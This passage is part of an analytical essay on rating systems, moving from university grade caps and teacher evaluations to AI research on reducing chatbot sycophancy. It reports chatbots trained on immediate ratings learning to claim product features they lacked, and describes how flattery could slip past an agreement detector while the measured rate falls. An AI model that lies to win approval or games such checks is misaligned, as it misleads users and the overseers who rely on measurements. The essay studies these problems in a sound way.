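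*The impact of grade ceilings on student grades and course evaluations* (Gorry, 2017) found that a small drop in grades produced a fairly large drop in ratings, though the effect seems to depend on how tight the cap is. A ceiling of 2.8 significantly lowered evaluations and led more students to withdraw, while a ceiling of 3.2 had a smaller effect that wasn't significant. A tenure committee that compared ratings from before and after a tight cap could easily mistake the effect of the grading change for a decline in teaching.

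Kotchen and Love's model predicts that professors will prepare more when a cap stops them from raising grades, because in the model they have no other way to raise their evaluations. The Wellesley study doesn't test this prediction, because it measured neither preparation nor learning. In practice, professors can also please students by other means, such as assigning less work.

Students could also avoid the cap. Enrolment in the affected courses fell by nearly 19 percent relative to other departments, and the number of majors fell by about 30 percent. Grades fell about twice as much as average for black students, and nearly as much for students with low initial test scores. Butcher and colleagues suggest that generous grading may have been hiding gaps in learning, which a college could now address. They also raise the possibility that the added pressure over grades made these students do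 worse. By spring 2006, averages in the affected departments had risen slightly above the cap.

*Changes to Wellesley College's Grading Policy* (Shennan, 2019) announced that Wellesley would abandon the policy from autumn 2019. The college now requires departments to discuss their grading every year. Princeton recommended in 2004 that no more than 35 percent of coursework grades be in the A range, according to a Harvard College report on grading (2023). Grade inflation seemed to slow, but one student said that friends wouldn't explain material to each other for fear of helping a competitor. Princeton removed the targets in 2014.

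### Harvard's limit on A's

Harvard has decided to try a cap despite these results. In May 2026 its Faculty of Arts and Sciences voted 458 to 201 to limit A's to 20 percent of the undergraduates in a course plus four more, according to Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*. A class of 20 can have up to eight A's, and a class of 100 can have up to 24. The limit takes effect in autumn 2027, and GBH (2026), a Boston broadcaster, reports that administrators will review it after three years. A Yale faculty committee has recommended capping average course grades at B, but Yale had made no formal change by May 2026.

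The argument for a grading rule that binds every professor is that becoming strict alone puts a professor at a disadvantage. Harvard's Subcommittee on Grading, in *A proposal for updating grading policies* (2026), wrote that many instructors feared losing students if they graded as they thought right, and that junior staff especially felt pressure from student evaluations. Butcher made the same point about Wellesley in Wellesley Magazine's *Anti-grade-inflation policies come of age*, saying "There is no individual incentive to change." Rinard (2026), in *I Voted for the Cap on A's*, reports that the share of A's in Harvard philosophy courses rose from 30 percent in 2015–16 to 66 percent last year.

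It is less clear that evaluations caused this. In figures from Harvard College, average grades rose by 0.41 points between 2002–03 and 2020–21 for both tenured professors and those still working toward tenure, and by 0.33 for teachers outside the tenure system. If fear of bad evaluations were the main cause, tenured professors should have raised their grades less than the others. But tenured professors still have to compete for students, and they may have followed their colleagues.

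Teachers' beliefs about evaluations may affect their grading more than the evaluations themselves do. *Reaching for the Gorgeous*, a blog essay on a 2025 Harvard report, says the university's researchers found that grades barely predicted evaluation scores, although faculty believed that strict grading lowered them. A cap on high grades could help even if that belief is mistaken, because it would keep teachers from grading leniently to protect their scores.

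However, Harvard's cap limits only A's, which leaves professors a lot of room to be lenient. A professor with 100 students could give 24 A's and 76 A-minuses, for an average of about 3.75, compared with Harvard's overall average of 3.80 in 2020–21. Professors can also make a course easier. Harvard's Subcommittee on Grading acknowledged that students may look for courses with little work instead of easy A's, but said "even that is progress."

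A professor can avoid the cap on A's by grading a course only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The subcommittee rejected a looser opt-out that would have kept letter grades, because students could have taken one or two capped courses seriously and filled the rest of their transcripts with uncapped A's. Without letter grades, professors can't please students by giving them an A. Harvard's introductory computer science course made satisfactory/unsatisfactory grading its default in 2017. Students who took it that way spent more time on the course and did about as well as those who took it for a letter grade, but students chose how to be graded, so the more curious ones may have picked the ungraded version. Johns Hopkins University ended a similar policy for first-semester students out of concern that they did worse in later semesters.

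Harvard's dean of undergraduate education has urged professors to start treating the cap as an "absolute maximum" this autumn. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms* (2026) found that 150 of the 152 courses in theatre, music and visual arts would have exceeded it in 2024–25. Some teachers there are writing stricter rubrics. A lecturer in physical theatre now gives more weight to weekly writing, attendance and punctuality, and doesn't know how he will grade a gifted performer who does poorly on them. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the danger is that rewarding what is easier to measure draws effort away from what is harder to measure.

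In *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026), The Harvard Crimson's editorial board objects that a common standard doesn't require the same distribution of grades in every course. In a course that admits only exceptionally well-prepared students, most might deserve an A. Like the grade adjustment, the cap can't distinguish lenient grading from high grades that students earned by learning a great deal.

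### Asking someone other than the current students

The remaining designs reduce the weight of student ratings. Harvard College's 2023 report recommended reviewing the role of evaluation scores in promotion and tenure, and replacing teaching awards that depended on those scores alone. Times Higher Education's *Harvard's grade cap won't restore academic standards* describes TEval, an initiative in which universities including Colorado Boulder, Kansas and Massachusetts Amherst are developing evaluations that combine peer review, classroom observation, teaching portfolios and evidence of learning. These systems address students' limited view of a teacher's work, since a colleague can tell whether a lecturer has left out the hardest topic. But their adoption isn't evidence that they improve teaching.

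Observation also gives the teacher a new person to please. She can prepare one excellent class for the visit, or teach in the style her colleague prefers. Two colleagues who observe each other can trade praise, as hosts and guests once could. The experiment with Chinese civil servants suggests a partial remedy, because they worked better when they didn't know which supervisor would evaluate them. A department could make unannounced visits or keep the choice of observer secret, though an observer can't stay anonymous in a seminar of 12 people.

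Judging teachers by their students' grades in later courses would come closest to rewarding help. The studies at Bocconi and the military academies used such grades to compare teachers, but they didn't test what happens when teachers' careers depend on those grades.

The main practical obstacle to judging teachers by their students' later results is chance. At the Air Force Academy, a teacher one standard deviation better than average raised later results by only about 5 percent of a standard deviation. In a section of 20 students, chance differences between them would move the average by about 22 percent of a standard deviation ($1/\sqrt{20}$). To reduce the effect of chance to the size of the teacher's effect, a university would need results from about 400 students per teacher, or five years of teaching four such sections a year. Adjusting for students' earlier test scores would lower that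 number, but collecting enough results would still take too long for many decisions about contracts.

Teachers could also manipulate the measure by advising weak students not to take the next course. The Air Force Academy avoided this problem because its later courses were compulsory. In an elective subject, the same advice might help a struggling student, and the university couldn't easily tell whether a teacher gave it for that reason or to manipulate the measure.

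## Rating designs tried with AI systems

A chatbot talks to enough people in a day that chance would matter little in judging it by how they do later, whereas a university would need years of results to judge a teacher this way. But the chatbot's developer rarely learns what those people did next. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) worked around this by having a language model simulate the consequences of a chatbot's advice before anyone rated it.

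### Rating advice after its consequences

The main test was set in an online shop. A customer needs a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the specifications of three products, but the customer has to ask about them. He then buys one of the products or nothing. Buying nothing has a utility of 0, and buying a product without the feature has a utility of −1. For a suitable product, utility is the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price he paid, so a customer who pays $1,000 when the cheapest suitable television was $800 gets 0.8.

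If the customer rates the chatbot as soon as they finish talking, he can only go by what he expects to happen. A hindsight rating replaces his expectation with a simulated outcome:

$$\text{immediate value} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)], \qquad \text{hindsight value} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}[U(s)]$$

Here $U$ is utility, $s$ is the true state, such as whether the television has 8K, $b$ is the customer's belief after the conversation, and $w$ is the simulator's belief. A chatbot that falsely promises 8K changes $b$ and so earns a better immediate rating, but it can't change $w$ as long as the simulator isn't given the conversation. The lie may still persuade the customer to buy the television, but the simulated television then turns out to lack 8K and the rating drops.

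Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models on either immediate or hindsight ratings. A larger Llama model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell below zero, and the chatbot learned to claim features that products didn't have. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and utility both rose. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two kinds of chatbot, and asked buyers for a rating before and after they learned whether the product met their needs.

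| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The result in the top row is the most worrying for a company that relies on A/B tests. People rated the two chatbots almost equally at the end of the conversation, so a company comparing those ratings would have found nothing wrong with the chatbot that misled them.

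This is good evidence that hindsight can help when a product either has a feature or doesn't. But people who didn't buy anything learned nothing more, so if the chatbot had wrongly told a customer that no product suited him, he had no reason to lower his rating. Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot could have avoided low ratings in the same way, by talking users out of their trips.

Liang and colleagues argue that mistakes by the simulator don't reward lying, because they don't depend on what the chatbot said. Such mistakes could still reward bad advice. For example, a simulator that always underestimated running costs would favour a chatbot that recommended expensive-to-run products.

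Hindsight ratings also raised utility substantially in two other simulated settings, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses, where immediate ratings again lowered it. They had much less effect on sycophancy. On a separate test of it, where lower is better, the original model scored 68.5 percent, the model trained on immediate ratings scored 70.0 percent, and the model trained on hindsight ratings scored 66.7 percent.

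Real consequences are harder to use than simulated ones. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls for training that rewards outcomes such as less regret and steady progress toward a person's goals, but acknowledges that such feedback is sparse and noisy. If someone regrets leaving a job six months after discussing it with a chatbot, the developer has to find out about the regret and then work out which of perhaps hundreds of answers contributed to it. Training therefore tends to follow the most plentiful signal, usually immediate approval. The paper doesn't report a trial of the delayed measures it proposes. Delayed ratings would also miss some harm, since Claude's users continued to approve of conversations that had left them with false beliefs.

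*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that uses the user's next message, so the delay is much shorter. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a paragraph and replies "I said YES or NO only". The method adds this complaint to the model's input and recalculates how likely each word of the original answer would have been. Words that become less likely count against the answer.

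Learning from users' replies picks up mistakes that they notice, without anyone clicking a button. But users may thank the model for flattery or insist that a correct answer is wrong. Unless the model can tell which complaints are justified, this method could teach it to give in to unjustified ones.

### Changing who rates

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who didn't write the prompt would reward agreement less than the user would. This depends on those people being less likely to share the user's mistake.

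By this reasoning, outside raters should help most with a slip in somebody's own spreadsheet and least with a popular myth, which more of them are likely to believe themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who hold a certain misconception choose the agreeing answer 70 percent of the time and everyone else chooses it 30 percent of the time. If the mistaken users rate the answers themselves, the agreeing answer wins 70 percent of comparisons. If outsiders rate them and a quarter share the misconception, it wins only 40 percent, and training will reduce agreement. But if 60 percent of the outsiders share the misconception, the agreeing answer wins 54 percent.

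Shapira and colleagues didn't test the conjecture, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Outsiders in Sharma and colleagues' study mostly chose corrections, but participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred approval even in imagined conflicts. Outsiders also know less about the user's situation, so someone who reads one paragraph about a difficult boss can't easily tell whether the complaint is fair.

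Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative groups of annotators, who may be less inclined to reward undeserved agreement. In the Community Alignment dataset, the annotators, who came from five countries, showed the weakest preference for agreement, but their instructions also differed from those in the other datasets. A larger group won't help if its members share a bias, such as the effect of stress that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose.

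A developer can also choose which raters to keep. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts, a large effect for what looks like routine data cleaning. The finding concerns judgements of harm, however, and filtering for consistency can still leave in raters who consistently enjoy flattery.

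Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest rebalancing the data according to whether the user's claim is valid. Suppose a dataset has 900 comparisons in which the user is right and the agreeing answer wins 80 percent of the time, and 100 in which the user is wrong and it wins 40 percent of the time. A crude reward model based only on whether an answer agrees would be trained on data in which agreement wins 76 percent of all comparisons. That figure falls to 60 percent if the developer gives the two groups equal total weight, and to 50 percent if the group with mistaken users gets three times the total weight of the other.

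At 50 percent, this reward model no longer favours agreeing with a mistaken user, but it doesn't favour agreeing with a correct one either. Rebalancing works better if the reward model can also learn to recognise which claims are valid. If raters like agreement with invalid claims, as Chatbot Arena's voters did on moral questions, giving those comparisons more weight would strengthen the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on rebalanced data or on ratings from a broader group.

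*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) replaces human raters with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method for surveys that asks each respondent for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than respondents predicted. Here the survey responses are many answers by one model to the same question.

Suppose a user wrongly suggests that the answer is B. The model answers A in 60 percent of its attempts and B in 40 percent, but predicts an even split every time. Without the part of the score that rewards accurate predictions, A gets $\ln(0.6/0.5)$, or about +0.18, and B gets $\ln(0.4/0.5)$, or about −0.22. Training then moves the model toward A, although nobody has told it which answer is right.

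On one dataset, this training reduced sycophancy from 23 to 4 percent and raised accuracy when the user suggested an answer from 80 to 93 percent. But rewarding only the predictions worked nearly as well, and the paper doesn't establish why, so it isn't clear that scoring the answers caused the improvement. The method also can't correct errors that don't come from sycophancy. If most of the model's attempts repeat the same error, the method can reward it.

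### Scoring answers against written criteria

Developers can keep users' reactions out of the reward, as Meta did with its chat characters, and have an AI judge score answers against written criteria. A judge can check an answer against a long document that a person has no time to read. But its scores depend on how the criteria are worded, and the wording can favour agreement by accident.

In the training experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, criteria that stressed values such as supportiveness led to 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than criteria that stressed their opposites. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views" and marked down answers that "challenge the user's position". Supportiveness had the largest gap of the 20 values, at 5.98 points.

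A copy trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately 37.9 percent of the time, so about two points of the three-point difference came from stressing the values and one came from stressing their opposites. A developer could probably avoid the two-point increase by rewriting criteria that ask for validation. Rewarding the opposite of kindness would lower the rate by only about one more point.

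Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, made the criteria much more specific. They started from Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its model should behave, and had an AI system turn it into 329 separate items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. Their experiments used 89 of these. An AI judge scores an answer $y$ on each item, and the reward is a weighted sum:

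$$r(y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(y)$$

Each item $k$ has a score $s_k$ and a weight $w_k$. A developer who dislikes the behaviour being rewarded can change one weight without collecting new ratings.

A judge can't recognise sycophancy from one answer, because praise for a poem may be sincere. Gaebler and colleagues therefore had the judge compare the answer with new answers to the same request with the user's opinion removed. If the chatbot praises a poem only when the user says he loves it, the answer gets a high sycophancy score.

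To find starting weights, the researchers had three AI models rank answers using the constitution as a guide, then calculated which weights best reproduced each model's rankings. Sycophancy got a positive weight for Google's Gemma, about zero for Qwen and a negative weight for GPT-OSS. Gemma's rankings rewarded sycophancy even though the constitution discourages it. In an ordinary reward model, that preference would have been hidden among billions of parameters, but here the researchers could see it and replace the positive weight with a penalty.

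They then used the revised reward to pick the best of several answers to each prompt and trained the models to imitate those answers. To test this, they asked each model to rate the same text from 1 to 5, once after the user said he liked it and once after he said he disliked it. A stronger penalty made the two ratings more alike for all three models. It also worked on written arguments, although the training texts had included only poems and mathematical solutions.

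This test shows that the user's opinion influenced the ratings less, but not that the ratings became more accurate, since a model that gave every poem a 3 would pass perfectly. Gaebler and colleagues also didn't use reinforcement learning, in which a chatbot keeps producing new answers and can find some that the judge scores wrongly. They warn that the developer still doesn't control any behaviour missing from the list, so strong training could push a chatbot toward an unlisted kind of flattery.

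### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

A developer can also keep the existing reward and subtract points when an answer agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues worked out how large the penalty $\lambda$ has to be:

$$\text{corrected reward} = r - \lambda A$$

$A$ is 1 if the answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 otherwise. In the earlier worked case, the chatbot agreed with such a belief 30 percent of the time before training, and agreeing answers received 0.4 points more reward than corrections. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{\beta(0.4-\lambda)}$. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.4$, the exponent is zero and agreement stays at 30 percent for any training strength $\beta$.

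Real answers don't all have one of two rewards, so the general formula compares averages:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

$m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the original chatbot's agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is the same average over its corrections. The penalty can differ from the gap in average reward. In the earlier case with one grovelling answer in ten, agreeing answers had a slightly lower average reward than corrections, yet training at $\beta = 1$ raised agreement from 30 to 37 percent. Preventing that rise requires a penalty of about 0.30.

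Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty changes the trained chatbot less than any other way of stopping training from increasing agreement. For example, it doesn't change how corrections rank against each other, so the chatbot can still learn to write clearer ones. But the penalty only prevents an increase, so a chatbot that was already sycophantic stays sycophantic. Yang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning, which comes before any training on preferences, generally caused the largest single rise in sycophancy.

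Detecting agreement with a false belief is harder. Suppose the detector can tell when a chatbot agrees but not whether the user is right, so it penalises all agreement. The table shows what would happen at $\beta = 5$ if the chatbot initially agreed with mistaken users 30 percent of the time and with correct users 90 percent of the time, and the reward favoured agreement by 0.4 in both cases.

| Penalty | Agreement when the user is wrong | Agreement when the user is right |
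|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 54% | 96% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 55% |

A developer who looked only at mistaken users would choose the largest penalty, and the chatbot would then fail to agree with nearly half of the users who were right.

A detector can also miss tactful agreement, such as an answer that leaves out the objections to a plan. Suppose half of the agreeing answers are tactful and the detector catches only the open ones. With a penalty of 0.4 and the same training pressure, open agreement would fall from 15 to 8 percent of answers, while tactful agreement would rise from 15 to 57 percent. Total sycophancy would more than double, but the rate measured by the detector would fall by about half.

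AI judges are about as reliable as people at this kind of task, but they still make plenty of errors that an AI system could exploit. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o and three people judged whether a response told the user that he had done something wrong. GPT-4o matched the majority of the three people 81.5 percent of the time, while the people agreed with each other 75.2 percent of the time.

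### A test of the penalty

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, used about 400 examples to train a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to detect sycophantic answers from the patterns of numbers a reward model produces internally as it reads them. They then subtracted the probe's score from the reward.

When the probe was trained only on questions of opinion, it learned to treat all agreement as sycophantic. Adding questions about whether a film review was positive or negative, which the user sometimes answered correctly, allowed the probe to learn that agreeing with a correct user isn't sycophancy.

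In a test of the penalty, a chatbot gave feedback on 300 poems after the user said they really liked the poem, said they really disliked it, or gave no opinion. For each poem, the chatbot wrote up to 32 drafts and the reward model picked the best. GPT-4 judged which feedback was more positive. Choosing from more drafts made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion with the ordinary reward of a model called UltraRM, but less with the penalised reward.

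With Starling-RM, a smaller reward model, choosing from more drafts reduced sycophancy even when the reward included no penalty for it. Adding the penalty reduced sycophancy further. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM may have lacked a bias toward sycophancy because all its training preferences came from AI systems, or because it was too small to learn one.

The experiment shows that a penalty can work when a developer selects among existing drafts. It doesn't show whether the probe would still work during long reinforcement learning, which could produce flattery that the probe doesn't detect. Poems are also an easy test. The researchers didn't measure whether the feedback would help anyone write a better poem, or whether the penalty made the chatbot worse at other tasks.

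### Adjusting public votes for style

Public rankings can correct for some of what voters like without changing how people vote. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(m_A - m_B + \gamma z)}}$$

Each model's strength is $m$, the difference in style between the two answers is $z$, and $\gamma$ is how much that difference sways voters. For length, $z$ is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, so a gap of 20 tokens matters much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens than between answers of 20 and 40. If $\gamma$ were 1.2, an answer twice as long as its rival would win 60 percent of votes between two equally strong models, and the adjusted ranking would remove this advantage.

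Length mattered much more than headings, bold text or lists. After the adjustment for length and formatting, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added controls for emojis and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time, and adjusting for tone lowered the rank of the experimental Llama 4 model that Meta had tuned for human preference. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54 percent of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to "roast" them. Voters may therefore reward a chatbot for matching the mood they asked for, which is different from rewarding flattery.

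Like the adjustment of teachers' ratings for grades, a style adjustment can remove credit for real quality. Explaining the reasoning step by step, for example, can make an answer both longer and better. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomised trials to separate the effects of style and quality. The adjustment also does not account for an answer's content, so a short, neutral reply that endorses a terrible plan is not marked down. A developer who trains a model on the original votes still trains it to suit voters' taste for length and cheerfulness.

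### The risk of needless disagreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues count unfair challenges separately from inappropriate agreement. A developer who tracked only inappropriate agreement could mistake a chatbot that disputed everything for an honest one. Gaebler and colleagues score harsh feedback and soft feedback as separate items, so a developer can penalise both. On a single scale from soft to harsh, penalising softness would reward harshness.

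Anderson and colleagues note that users complain both when a chatbot affirms everything and when it becomes cold. They propose letting users choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge who carries out requests, a collaborator who thinks a problem through with them, or a coach who challenges them. The chatbot would have to explain its disagreements, and the user could overrule it.

Letting users choose would suit people who already want criticism. Many others might not choose criticism, since most participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment picked the flattering chatbot after trying the alternatives. These participants were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, so they seem to have picked it for other reasons.

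Companies may be able to remove some flattery without losing users. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants slightly disliked a chatbot that the researchers had made more sycophantic than usual. They also preferred the newer GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o, asking to use it again 5.6 percentage points more often. But the ordinary chatbot may already have been as agreeable as people wanted, so the experiment doesn't show that users would welcome much less flattery.

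The table compares the designs by whether they deal with three faults in ratings: people rate before they know the consequences, can't check all of the work, and like being agreed with.

| Design | Early judgement | Hidden work | Liking for agreement | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated hindsight ratings | Yes, where outcomes are clear | Partly, by exposing false promises | Partly | Moderate: 200 people tested the chatbots, but simulated ratings trained them |
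| Independent labellers | No | No | Partly, if few share the user's mistake | Weak: indirect evidence only |
| Broader groups of raters | No | No | Possibly | Weak: no training test |
| Rebalancing by validity | No | No | Partly, if raters favour corrections | Weak: no training test |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | No | No; it can preserve the model's errors | Yes, by removing human raters | Limited: large effect on one dataset, cause unclear |
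| Written criteria with adjustable weights | No | Partly, if the judge can check the work | Yes, if the criteria penalise it | Moderate: worked on three models without reinforcement learning |
| Agreement penalty | No | No | Yes, with a reliable detector | Moderate: a proof and a small test on poems |
| Style adjustment of votes | No | No | No; it corrects for length, formatting and tone | Moderate for rankings, but observational |
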